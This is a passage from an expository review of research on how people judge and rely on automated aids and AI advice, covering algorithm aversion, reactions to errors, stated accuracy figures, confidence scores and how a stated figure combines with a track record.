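Seeing the model fail therefore brought people's beliefs about its accurate forecasts closer to the truth. In the first experiment, participants saw 15 forecasts, of which about three would have been within 5 percentiles. Among people who saw only the model's results, the average estimate fell from 47% to 28%, which matches the benchmark if their initial belief carried as much weight as about eight observed forecasts. People who also saw their own results lowered their estimate less, as if their initial belief carried as much weight as about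 27. Neither result suggests that people gave the errors too much weight.

Answers about the average size of the model's errors suggest the opposite. In the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 participants, people who had seen both sets of results thought the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average, when it missed by about 4.4. They were almost exactly right about their own errors, at 8.3 ranks. This is some of the better evidence that people are too pessimistic about a machine, but the smaller airline experiment did not show the same pattern. In that experiment, people who had seen the model's results gave a lower average than people who had seen nothing. A few very high answers can also raise the average on a scale from 0 to 50.

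Participants answered all these questions after choosing, so those who had just decided against the model may have understated its accuracy to justify their choice. Even so, beliefs about accuracy do not explain the whole effect. In the larger airline experiment, among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

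Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing human results significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one. But people's numeric estimates of accuracy fell by similar proportions. In the larger airline experiment, seeing the model's results cut the number of states people expected it to get exactly right from 30 to 15. When people made their own forecasts and saw the results, the number they expected to get right themselves fell from 17 to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, and the model's fell by more states because people had expected more of it.

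### Machines and human experts making the same mistake

A fairer comparison is to give people identical advice and change only the description of the adviser. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three online experiments that did this, with final samples of 268 to 281 people. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers of a fictional mineral. The researchers told them that the advice came from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague, and that this adviser was more than 90% reliable. All ten recommendations were correct for half the participants, while the rest received an obviously wrong seventh recommendation, such as to grant a full loan to someone with no job and heavy debts.

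The error did not lower trust in the machines more than trust in the human in any of the three experiments. Participants trusted the human more whether or not there had been an error. In the X-ray task, for example, average trust was 83 out of 100 for the colleague, 70 for the decision support system and 66 for the AI. With around 50 people or fewer in each group, a small difference in how people reacted to the error could have gone undetected, but a strong effect of the perfect automation schema should have been visible.

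The error did not lower people's reliability estimates too far, either. In the loan task, people who saw no error gave an average estimate of 86.4%, and people who saw one gave 82.7%. Replacing one success in ten with an error lowers the benchmark estimate by 1 ÷ (*w* + 10), where *w* is the weight of the prior, measured in cases. With a flat prior, this is 8.3 points. The actual difference of 3.7 points corresponds to a *w* of about 17, which is plausible for people who had just heard that the adviser was more than 90% reliable. For the X-ray task, the published statistics imply a difference of about six points.

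Yet people underestimated the advisers' reliability in all three tasks. The average estimate was 77% for the X-rays and 75% for the containers, although the true figure was 90% or 100%. In the X-ray task, even people who saw no error must have put the reliability at around 80%, so overweighting errors cannot explain their low estimates. Participants received no feedback during the ten trials, so they may have thought that some correct recommendations were wrong.

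In a later experiment, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023, *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*) told participants that advice on simulated X-rays came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant saw perfect advice, then a period with failure, then perfect advice again. Perceived reliability fell and recovered for all three advisers, and people were equally forgiving of each. Estimates were highest for the expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice, so whether people seem to prefer machines or humans depends on the human's expertise. Rieger and colleagues call the lower trust in AI an "imperfect automation schema", but the order would also make sense if people thought an AI was better than a novice and worse than an expert.

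### Mistakes on easy cases

An error may do more damage when the user could easily have got the case right. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with a simulated aid for detecting targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for another. The group whose aid missed targets on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials. In a second experiment, misses and false alarms had similar effects. Neither measure shows how far people misjudged the aid's accuracy, because disagreement measures reliance and trust is not a numeric estimate.

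An error on an easy case may be real evidence about an aid's competence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an aid is good, which means it is right on 99.5% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. Otherwise it is poor, and is right on 80% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. The user therefore expects it to be right on 68% of hard cases. An error on a hard case should lower that estimate only to 67%, because good aids often fail on hard cases too. An error on an easy case raises the probability that the aid is poor from 10% to 82%, so the estimate for hard cases should fall to 54%.

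This reasoning works only if the cases that are hard for people are also hard for the aid. In Madhavan and colleagues' first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets never missed a difficult one, so people who doubted it on difficult trials were rejecting its best advice. Their conclusion was sensible given human experience, but the researchers had designed the aid to break the usual pattern. Counting every error equally would not have helped them much more, because it too would have understated the aid's accuracy on difficult trials.

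More recent evidence suggests that an apparent blunder can have only a slight effect on how much people use the next piece of advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their judgements of images after an AI recommendation. It counts the AI as having made an obvious mistake, in the participant's eyes, when the AI contradicted a judgement the participant was very sure of and the participant hardly changed it. In the raw data, participants moved less towards the AI's recommendation on the next task. But people who rarely change their minds produce more of these events, and after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, participants moved only 0.7 percentage points less. This measures the influence of the AI's advice, and the AI may have been right when the participant thought it was wrong.

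### False alarms, misses and timing

Users may be right to react differently to false alarms and misses, because a false alarm is evidence about the reliability of an aid's alarms and a miss is evidence about the reliability of its silences. The airport scanner's alarms are right 16% of the time, and its silences are right 99.9% of the time. An officer who knows this expects most alarms to be false, so one more false alarm should hardly lower the officer's estimate of the alarms' reliability, while a hit should raise it about five times as much. A miss, if the officer ever learns of it, should lower the estimate for silences nearly 1,900 times as much as a correct silence raises it.

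Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, had younger and older adults steer a simulated farm vehicle along a track while a system warned them of collisions. Depending on the condition, the system made either false alarms or misses, and its errors occurred throughout the session, only in the first half or only in the second half. The habits participants developed depended on the type of error and differed between alarms and silences, as we would expect if people kept separate beliefs about each. People with experience of farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms.

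People perceived the aid as less reliable when its errors were more recent. This is a recency effect, so it does not show that errors weigh more than successes. A person who gives recent cases extra weight will also overestimate the reliability of an aid that failed early and then did well.

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people rated their trust in an automated car after each intersection. Trust rose gradually while the car performed well, dropped sharply once people saw that it was imperfect, and recovered gradually if it made no further mistakes. With a flat prior, the benchmark estimate should fall by 11 percentage points if the first error comes after five successes, by 4 points after 20 successes and by 1 point after 100. A sharp drop is therefore reasonable early on, but after a long record it needs another explanation, such as a belief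 that the aid has developed a fault.

### Remembering too many errors

Asking people how many errors they saw avoids the problem of their prior beliefs, since the right answer is the recorded number. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, did this in two experiments with 208 and 163 students. Participants used forecasts from fictitious services to decide whether a school should close because of snow. After every decision, they saw how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had pointed to the right decision. Over 20 forecasts, one group saw two errors and the other saw six.

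At the end, participants recalled how often the forecasts had been wrong. The table compares their average answers with those of two imaginary people, one who counts every error twice and one who moves the true error rate a fifth of the way to 50%.

| Actual error rate | Remembered, experiment 1 | Remembered, experiment 2 | Counts every error twice | Moves a fifth of the way to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
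| 10% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 30% | 32% | 32% | 46% | 34% |

A pull towards the middle of the scale fits people's estimates better than double-counting of errors does. People who saw two errors answered as if they had seen three or four, which looks like overweighting and which double-counting would explain well. But people who saw six errors remembered the rate almost correctly, whereas double-counting would have led them to say 46%. Careless answers would also raise the average when the true rate is as low as 10%.

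Another possibility is that people counted as errors the forecasts that were an inch out but still led to the right decision. The group that saw two errors also saw two of these forecasts, and the group that saw six errors saw four. Counting them all would give error rates of 20% and 50%, so this cannot explain why the second group's answers were nearly correct.

Short also varied the apparent cause of the errors. In half the trials, participants saw weather data alongside the forecast. In the first experiment, the data supported the forecast even when it was wrong, so the errors seemed to come from unpredictable weather. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so an attentive participant could tell that the forecasting algorithm had made a mistake. The remembered error rates were almost the same in both experiments. Overall trust at the end was somewhat lower in the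 second, as might be expected if people forgive bad luck more readily than bad calculation. Some participants found the weather data confusing, so they may not have noticed what caused the errors.

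## What people conclude from a stated accuracy figure

People who are told how accurate an aid is should not need to count its successes and failures. But they still have to believe the figure, work out what it implies for the judgement they are making, and decide whether the aid is more likely to be right than they are. Many people seem to accept a figure when they first hear it, and most of the difficulty comes in the later steps.

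### Whether people believe the figure

In the face-matching experiment, the median estimate matched the figure people had just heard. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, people gave their estimates only after ten cases, and the average estimates were lower than the stated figure. People may believe a figure at first and then doubt it when the aid disagrees with them.

Some people don't take in the stated figure. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether written statements were true with the help of a simulated AI lie detector. Afterwards, they asked participants to pick the detector's accuracy from six options and excluded the 52 of 493 recruits who chose wrongly, but in ordinary use nobody screens out such people.

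Most experiments on stated accuracy measure only what people do. Du and colleagues also asked participants how reliable they thought a threat detector was, but left the answers out of their published analysis because they considered them less relevant to the study.

### The calculation each figure leaves to the user

In that experiment, 60 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while watching for people in photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one task's display at a time, and each switch took half a second. A simulated detector announced "Danger" when it registered a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Each student used a less reliable detector for 50 ten-second trials and a more reliable one for another 50, and learned after each trial whether their response had been correct. The researchers did not tell the students that threats appeared in 30% of trials.

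One group heard the detector's overall accuracy, another its two predictive values, and the third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate. The researchers made sure that everyone could calculate their own group's figures from a table of counts. The main difference was in how often students left a silence unchecked:

| Figures the group heard | Less reliable detector | Silences left unchecked | More reliable detector | Silences left unchecked |
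|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Predictive values (alarms, silences) | 54%, 92% | 84% | 78%, 97% | 91% |
| Hit rate, correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69% | 38% | 93%, 89% | 60% |

Unless students already knew that 92% of silences were correct, they had to work it out from the hit and correct-rejection rates, which meant estimating how common threats were and then combining three numbers. With threats in 30% of trials, the less reliable detector is correctly silent in about 48% of trials (69% of the 70% without a threat) and wrongly silent in about 4% (13% of the 30% with one), so about 48 of every 52 silences are correct. A student who skipped this calculation and read the 69% as the reliability of a silence would expect a threat behind almost one silence in three, when the true figure was one in thirteen, and would therefore think it sensible to check most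 silences.

Overall accuracy is easier to use but less specific. The 74% figure was too low for silences and too high for alarms. The group that heard it scored about as well on the two tasks combined as the group that heard predictive values, and both did better than the third group. On unchecked silences, however, Du and colleagues report significant differences only between the predictive-value group and the other two.

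Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. By this standard, if a detector is right 92% of the time when it stays silent, its user should leave 92% of those cases unchecked. That is questionable, because a person who cannot tell which cases are wrong gains nothing by checking a random 8% of them. Participants lost at most five points for missing a threat, so checking when the detector was silent saved them less than 0.4 points on average. If each check took more than that from their tracking score, the best policy was never to check, and even the predictive-value group checked too often.

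The format of the accuracy figures did not significantly affect students' trust or how often they responded to an alarm by reporting a threat without looking at the photographs. Students in every group checked most of the less reliable detector's alarms. Some said they found the tracking task boring and preferred looking at the photographs, a reason for checking that doesn't depend on the stated accuracy.

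Earlier studies that Du and colleagues review roughly fit the same pattern. In 2004 Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that an automated monitor's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and found no benefit compared with people in a previous study who had not been told. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a predictive value instead. Their 24 participants used a simulated combat aid whose "friendly" identifications were always right, but whose "unknown" response could mean an enemy, a friend or a neutral person. The half who were told the predictive value of "unknown" matched their responses to the aid's reliability better than the others did.

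Yet belief in the aid's reliability did not correlate with reliance in Wang and colleagues' experiment. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. In a follow-up by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, people relied on the aid more appropriately when the probability was part of the aid's display instead of separate from it, and when it was shown as a random mesh pattern instead of a pie chart. But in a sonar task by Fletcher and colleagues, rings showing how likely a target was did not make people better at telling targets from noise.

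### Identical advice under different labels

If people use a stated accuracy figure, changing the figure but not the advice should change what they do. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether real speed daters wanted to see each other again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but depending on their group, they read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, or read no figure.

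He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that stated accuracy had a small but significant effect on how often people agreed with a model. People who saw no figure agreed with the model in about 75% of their final answers. Figures of 60% or 70% made no difference, and figures of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. Someone who believed the model was 95% accurate and could not spot its errors should have agreed with it every time. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct prediction had no significant effect, so a lack of motivation is probably not the main reason people didn't agree more often, though ten cents is a small incentive.

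A stated accuracy figure can increase people's reliance on an aid even when it should end that reliance. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, either alone or with help from a real classifier that was 87% accurate. Eighty people did each version of the task. Those working alone were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Those who saw the classifier's verdicts were right 62% of the time, and those who also read that it was about 87% accurate were right 75% of the time.

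Lai and Tan then gave other groups the same verdicts with false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50%. Agreement with the classifier fell only slightly as the figure fell. Even people told that the classifier was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice, followed it significantly more than people given no figure.

Adding "correct 5 out of 10 times" to the statement that the classifier was 50% accurate lowered agreement with it by about ten percentage points, to roughly the level without any figure. The two statements mean the same thing, so some people had evidently not understood what 50% accuracy implied. People who saw the clearer wording still followed many of the classifier's verdicts. Their accuracy was not significantly different from the 62% accuracy of people who saw verdicts without a figure, and they could hardly have reached that level otherwise.

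Following a machine that is right half the time does not lower people's accuracy if their own guesses are no better, which may be why they were so willing to do it. That does not explain why stating a figure of 50% increased agreement. Perhaps people take any figure as a sign that somebody has tested the machine. In the same study, highlighting random words in the reviews also increased agreement, so extra detail on the screen may persuade people even when it is meaningless. However, in a later study of deceptive reviews, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase people's trust in the classifier's predictions.

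In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) told groups of 103, 147 and 104 people that the same advice about a painting's period was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate, respectively. Participants rated each painting on a slider, saw the advice and rated the painting again, without learning the right answer. Mostly the same factors predicted how people used the advice in all three groups. For example, they were less likely to move the slider when they were already confident or when the advice agreed with them. This comparison doesn't show whether people in the 95% group took the advice more often.

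The main experiments show more clearly that a stated accuracy figure does not by itself determine how much people rely on advice. Everyone read that the advice was 80% accurate, but half thought it came from an AI and half thought it came from a person. For paintings, 52% of responses changed after advice thought to come from an AI, and 46% after identical advice thought to come from a person. For spotting sarcasm, which most participants thought people did better than AI, the order reversed, with 34% changing after AI advice and 40% after human advice. Participants seem to have combined the figure with their existing opinion of the source. That would be reasonable if they doubted the figure, but if they believed it, the source should not have mattered.

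### Explaining the figure with an analogy

If people underuse accuracy figures because percentages are hard to grasp, a familiar comparison should help. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people. For each of ten loan applications, participants decided whether to approve it, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendations. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the accuracy figure and a comparison saying the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

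Stating the system's accuracy, with or without an analogy, had no significant effect on how often people followed it. Final decisions were right 54% of the time without a figure, 55% with a figure alone and 48% with both a figure and an analogy. The drop in the analogy group was statistically significant but amounted to less than one decision in ten.

People who knew the subject of their analogy well reported understanding the system better, but they did not use it better. Others interpreted the analogy through their own opinion of its subject. One participant wrote, "I find the weather forecast to be wrong most of the time", so the comparison probably implied an accuracy well below 75% to that person. A quarter of those who disliked their analogy said the percentage was already clear enough. In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn and relied on the system about as much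 with each, although most knew very little about French trains. Everyone in the follow-up saw analogies, so it could not show whether analogies had made decisions worse.

The system's advice was right in seven of the ten cases, so participants would have done much better by copying it. He and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their own skill. Ignoring a system they believed was 75% accurate would have made sense only if they expected to get at least 75% right themselves, or thought they could spot its mistakes. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got only 43% right. This explanation is a guess, however, because the researchers did not ask participants in the main experiment how well they expected to do.

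A simpler possibility is that people learned nothing new from the 75% figure. Before seeing the aid work, students in the ship-classification experiments assumed it would be right about 70% of the time. If the loan participants assumed something similar, reading "75%" would hardly have changed their belief, however well they understood the figure. This would also help explain why only figures of 90% and above increased agreement in the speed-dating task, but not why a figure of 60% did not reduce it.

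### A confidence figure for each answer

Users cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which answers to doubt. A confidence score for each answer might help them do so, but they also need to do better than the aid where its confidence is low. Suppose an aid gives half its answers with high confidence and gets 95% of those right, but only 65% of the rest, for 80% overall. Someone who gets 70% right in both halves can reach 82.5% by accepting the high-confidence answers and deciding the other cases alone. If the low-confidence cases are also harder for the person, who gets only 60% of them right, the same strategy gives 77.5%, which is worse than accepting all the aid's answers.

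This may be why displaying confidence scores can bring people's trust closer to a system's reliability without making their decisions more accurate, a finding that *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises from earlier evidence. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers had similar confidence.

Loconte and colleagues combined both kinds of figure. Their lie detector was either 54% or 89% accurate, and showed each verdict on a slider from confidently deceptive to confidently truthful. Participants gave their own verdicts on an identical slider. They followed the accurate detector more closely, but still performed worse than it. For a true statement and a lie picked at random, the accurate detector rated the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, and people using it did so 76% of the time. People using the poor detector did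 so 57% of the time, about the same as the detector's own 54%.

Participants' ratings differed more from the detector's as its confidence rose, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as resistance to confident AI. Part of this increase would occur even if participants treated all verdicts alike. Someone who always moves the slider half as far from the midpoint as the detector did will differ from it by 5 points when the detector is 10 points from the midpoint, and by 20 points when it is 40 points away.

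That does not explain why participants resisted accusations more than acquittals. On a 100-point scale, their ratings were on average 19 points more truthful than the detector's when it classified a statement as a lie, but only 5 points more deceptive when it classified one as true. People may dislike calling someone a liar. They may also have thought that lies were rare, since the instructions did not say that half the statements were false. If only one statement in ten were a lie, and the detector correctly classified 89% of lies and 89% of true statements, only 47% of its accusations would be correct. Participants who assumed lies were that rare would have had good reason to doubt the accusations, even though their assumption was wrong.

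Loconte and colleagues also collected evidence on self-assessment, which the loan study lacked. Participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). Even those with the 89% detector rated themselves slightly better on average, at 5.95 against a midpoint of 5.5. Participants who rated themselves more highly moved further from the detector's verdicts.

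A language model's confidence score may itself be unreliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer presented as their own with their confidence in an answer presented as the user's. The models were more confident in their own answers and less well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy that was at least 9.8 percentage points wider on all three measures of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that scores depend on how the developer obtains them, so a score that is accurate with one prompt may not be with another. A user who takes "90% confident" at face value could therefore be wrong through no fault of their own.

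### What a stated figure leaves out

The speed-dating experiment shows that even a true accuracy figure may be a poor guide to a user's own cases. To avoid deceiving participants, Yin and colleagues built four models that were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% accurate on 500 test cases. They then chose 40 other cases on which all four models made the same predictions, and 80% of those predictions were right. A participant who applied the stated figure to these cases would have overestimated the 95% model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and underestimated the 60% model's by 20.

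Yin and colleagues selected those cases deliberately, but the same thing can happen whenever the test cases differ from the user's. The hotel-review classifier was 87% accurate on reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and crowdworkers wrote all the fake ones for research. Lai and Tan warn against expecting such high accuracy at detecting deception in general. A person using the classifier on restaurant reviews, or on fakes by professional marketers, would not know what accuracy to expect.

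The number of test cases also matters. An aid that got 19 out of 20 cases right and one that got 475 out of 500 right can both be described as 95% accurate, but the shorter record is much weaker evidence.

An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate people are on their own. People judging the reviews alone did no better than chance, so 87% was an improvement, though it may sound modest for a machine. The loan participants would have had a better reason to follow a 75% system if they had known that people working alone got only 43% right. An experienced loan officer who usually got 85% right would have had good reason to overrule the same system.

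People do not always look for the missing information that matters most. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less to whether the training data were relevant. Yin and colleagues also mention a survey by Kay and colleagues, in which people deciding whether a classifier was good enough tended to put more weight on its hit rate than on its positive predictive value. Focusing on the hit rate makes sense for someone who mainly fears misses, but judging how likely an alarm is to be correct requires the positive predictive value.

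*In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that people rated imaginary decision processes as more trustworthy when the descriptions explained how the AI model had been trained and tested. Such explanations should raise trust only if the tests were good and relevant, and should lower it otherwise.

Counts can supply several of the missing facts. For the less reliable drone detector, a designer could write: "In 50 trials, 15 of which contained a threat, the detector gave 24 alarms, 13 of them correct, and stayed silent 26 times, 24 of them correctly." From this, the user can see the size of the test, how common threats were and both predictive values without using Bayes' rule. Du and colleagues recommend testing such counts against percentages, and testing whether people make better use of hit and correct-rejection rates when they know how common threats are.

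## When the stated figure and the track record disagree

Someone who has read that an aid is 90% accurate may then watch it get only 30 of 40 cases right, or 75%. Both figures are evidence, so a sensible estimate lies between them. The beta-binomial benchmark gives the exact estimate once the person decides how many observed cases the stated figure should count as.

Suppose the person treats it as worth 20 cases. A stated 90% then counts as 18 correct judgements and 2 errors, and adding the 40 observed cases gives 48 correct out of 60, or 80%. Someone who had read "60%" would start with 12 correct and 8 errors, and would end at 42 out of 60, or 70%. If the aid's true accuracy is 75%, these two people are equally far from the truth, and more experience corrects both estimates at the same speed:

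| Stated accuracy | Estimate after 40 cases (30 correct) | Estimate after 400 cases (300 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | 74.3% |

If a person gives the stated figure the weight of *w* cases and has seen *n* cases, the fraction of the original gap that remains is *w* ÷ (*w* + *n*). If the original gap was 15 points, someone who gave the figure the weight of 200 cases would still be five points off after 400 cases.

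A stated figure from a test on 500 cases just like the user's deserves as much weight as 500 cases of the user's own experience with the aid. A figure that comes from different cases, or from a salesperson, deserves much less.

### A high claim that faded and a low claim that lasted

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told different groups that a simulated warehouse automation was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when it was actually right 75% of the time. Participants did two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in the other.

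At the start, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of the groups told 90% no longer differed from the true figure of 75% in either experiment. The groups told 60% kept underestimating the automation's reliability to the end, even over four days. The benchmark predicts no such asymmetry, because both claims were wrong by 15 points.

The result may owe more to a general tendency to underestimate the automation than to low claims having a stronger effect. Suppose the automation is 75% reliable and something lowers everyone's estimate by five points. After 40 cases, the benchmark estimates of 80%, 75% and 70% for the groups that heard the high, correct and low figures become 75%, 70% and 65%. Compared with the actual reliability, the high claim then seems to have no remaining effect and the low claim seems to have caused a ten-point error. But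 both groups' estimates still differ by five points from those of the group that heard the correct figure, so that group is a better standard of comparison than the actual reliability.

A weakness of this explanation is that the effect of the high claim should have faded with experience, leaving that group's estimates below 75% too. The explanation holds only if the claim was still raising their estimates on the last day or the shortfall was too small to detect.

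People may also have had good reason to drop the high claim sooner. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes two and a half times as many errors as a 90% claim implies, which is easy to notice. A record of 30 correct out of 40 is about 40 times as likely from a 75% aid as from a 90% aid, but only about seven times as likely from a 75% aid as from a 60% aid. Someone who judges whether the claim is true or false, instead of averaging it with the record, should therefore reject the high claim first. But after 75 correct out of 100, the ratios are about 10,000 and 150, so that person should reject both claims. This could explain a difference on the first day, but probably not one on the fourth.

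Low claims may also be more believable. Sellers often exaggerate how good a product is and rarely understate it, so a listener might be more confident in a low figure. If participants gave the 60% claim as much weight as 100 cases, their estimate after 400 cases would still be 72%. Their initial expectations cannot confirm or rule this out, because two people can both expect 60% with very different confidence. Asking participants how sure they were would have helped to test this explanation.

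Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups in how much they used the automation. Use generally stayed the same or rose with experience, whatever figure people had heard. The results are therefore probably not due to people distrusting the aid, avoiding it and never discovering how good it was.

### Why use hardly differed

People's estimates of an aid's reliability affect how often they use it only if the estimates change which option looks better. If checking every package takes time away from the other task, following the automation may be worthwhile at 60% reliability as well as at 90%. People can then disagree about how reliable it is and still use it equally often.

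Practice may also lead people to use an aid more, regardless of its stated reliability. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people track a moving target and look for threats with an imperfect aid. Over the four quarters of the experiment, people became significantly more likely to act on the aid's alarms and significantly more likely not to check when it was silent.

What people are told about an automated aid can affect how they use it at first. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, a report for the farm-machinery company Deere, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) gave younger and older adults different descriptions of an automated system. Participants in the main study received packages and dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse. Even subtle differences in the descriptions changed what they expected and how much they depended on the system. The effect lasted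 through some successes and failures but disappeared with longer experience, when people were guided more by the errors they saw during alarms. Older adults followed the system more overall, but their behaviour changed in much the same way as that of younger adults.

The two warehouse studies are compatible if a stated figure affects what people believe about an aid for longer than it affects how they use it. People who have settled into a routine with an aid have little reason to revisit their opinion of it, so if an experimenter asks them for its reliability as a percentage, their answer may still reflect the figure they were first given.

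### Speed-dating predictions before and after feedback

The second half of the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues tested how much a stated accuracy figure matters once people know how a model has performed for them. After 20 predictions, a screen showed participants how many they had got right on their own and how many the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%, whether participants had been told its accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or had been given no figure. Participants then made 20 more predictions.

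The researchers measured how often people's final answers agreed with the model, how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing, and how much they said they trusted it, from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of the variation between people that stated accuracy explained:

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
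| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects were statistically significant. The shares of variation fell by around four-fifths. Because these shares grow with the square of the differences between groups, the differences shrank by a little more than half, if the spread within groups stayed the same. Under the benchmark, 20 observed cases would shrink the differences this much if people gave the stated figure the weight of about 14 to 18 cases. The comparison is rough because none of the three measures is an estimate of reliability. The trust ratings are also less informative about the first half, since people gave both ratings at the end.

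Participants were told only that the stated figure came from "a large data set". If its 500 cases had been representative of the cases participants saw, 20 more should have shrunk the differences by only 4%. By that standard, people gave their own short record far too much weight. But they couldn't know whether the test cases resembled theirs, and for most groups the stated figure was far off. Yin and colleagues note that relying on one's own experience is useful when real cases differ from test cases, but that a handful of predictions can make a good model look bad.

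The "experience" in this experiment was also a stated figure. Participants saw only a score for all 20 predictions and never learned whether any particular one was right. They had to reconcile two summaries, one from other people's cases and one from their own. They did not have to remember errors or keep a running estimate, so we can infer little from the results about how people learn from one outcome at a time.

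### When the record is very good or very bad

In a second experiment, 757 people read that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and the model then scored either 55% or 100% in the first half. After a perfect score, people who had read "90%" still followed the model more than people who had read "60%". After a score of 55%, the two groups did not differ significantly.

This resembles the asymmetry in the warehouse. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 11 out of 20 or worse in only about one run in 17,000, and a model that is right 60% of the time would score 20 out of 20 in about one run in 27,000. People therefore should have rejected the 90% claim after seeing 11 correct answers and the 60% claim after seeing 20, but they seem to have rejected only the 90% claim.

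But the pattern could have arisen without any difference in belief. A model that scores 55% is little use to someone who can do about as well alone, so it makes sense to ignore it whatever its stated accuracy. Also, when the researchers widened the gap between the stated figures to 50% and 90% in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, stated accuracy affected trust even after a score of 55%.

The third experiment also isolated the effect of the track record most clearly. The model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, but everyone saw identical predictions in the second. People followed the model significantly more after a better first half, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

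### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, including the people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80%. If perceived reliability alone determined reliance, these people should have followed it less.

Seeing their own scores may explain this. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model in the first half. Someone who expected to get 80% right but got 60% would have good reason to follow an 80% accurate model more, even if they had hoped it would be 95% accurate.

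Yin and colleagues checked this by looking at people whose own score fell between the model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy. For example, someone might have read "60%", scored 70% and then learned that the model had scored 80%. If that person still believed the stated figure, they should have trusted the model less after learning their own score. Among the 146 people in this position who had read "60%", switching instead rose by 15 percentage points in the group paid a flat fee and 11 points in the group with a bonus for accuracy.

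Every group saw the feedback screen, so practice could account for part of the increase. It cannot explain all of it, because reliance did not rise significantly among people who had read "90%", seen the model score 55% and done even worse themselves. If people simply compared the model's accuracy with their own, this group should have followed it more. A large shortfall from the stated accuracy may make people doubt a model even when it still outperforms them.

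### Adding a confidence score

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its accuracy in the first half of the task was 55% or 95%. Confidence scores ranged from 50% to 80% for one set of models and from 80% to 100% for the other. The predictions and confidence scores came from real models.

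After each prediction, participants also gave the probability that the model was right. The average of these answers is the closest measure of perceived reliability in any of the speed-dating experiments. The next table shows how far each kind of information affected people in the second half, when everyone saw the same predictions. The effects are differences between the high and low groups, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*):

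| Measure | Confidence scores | Stated accuracy | First-half score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

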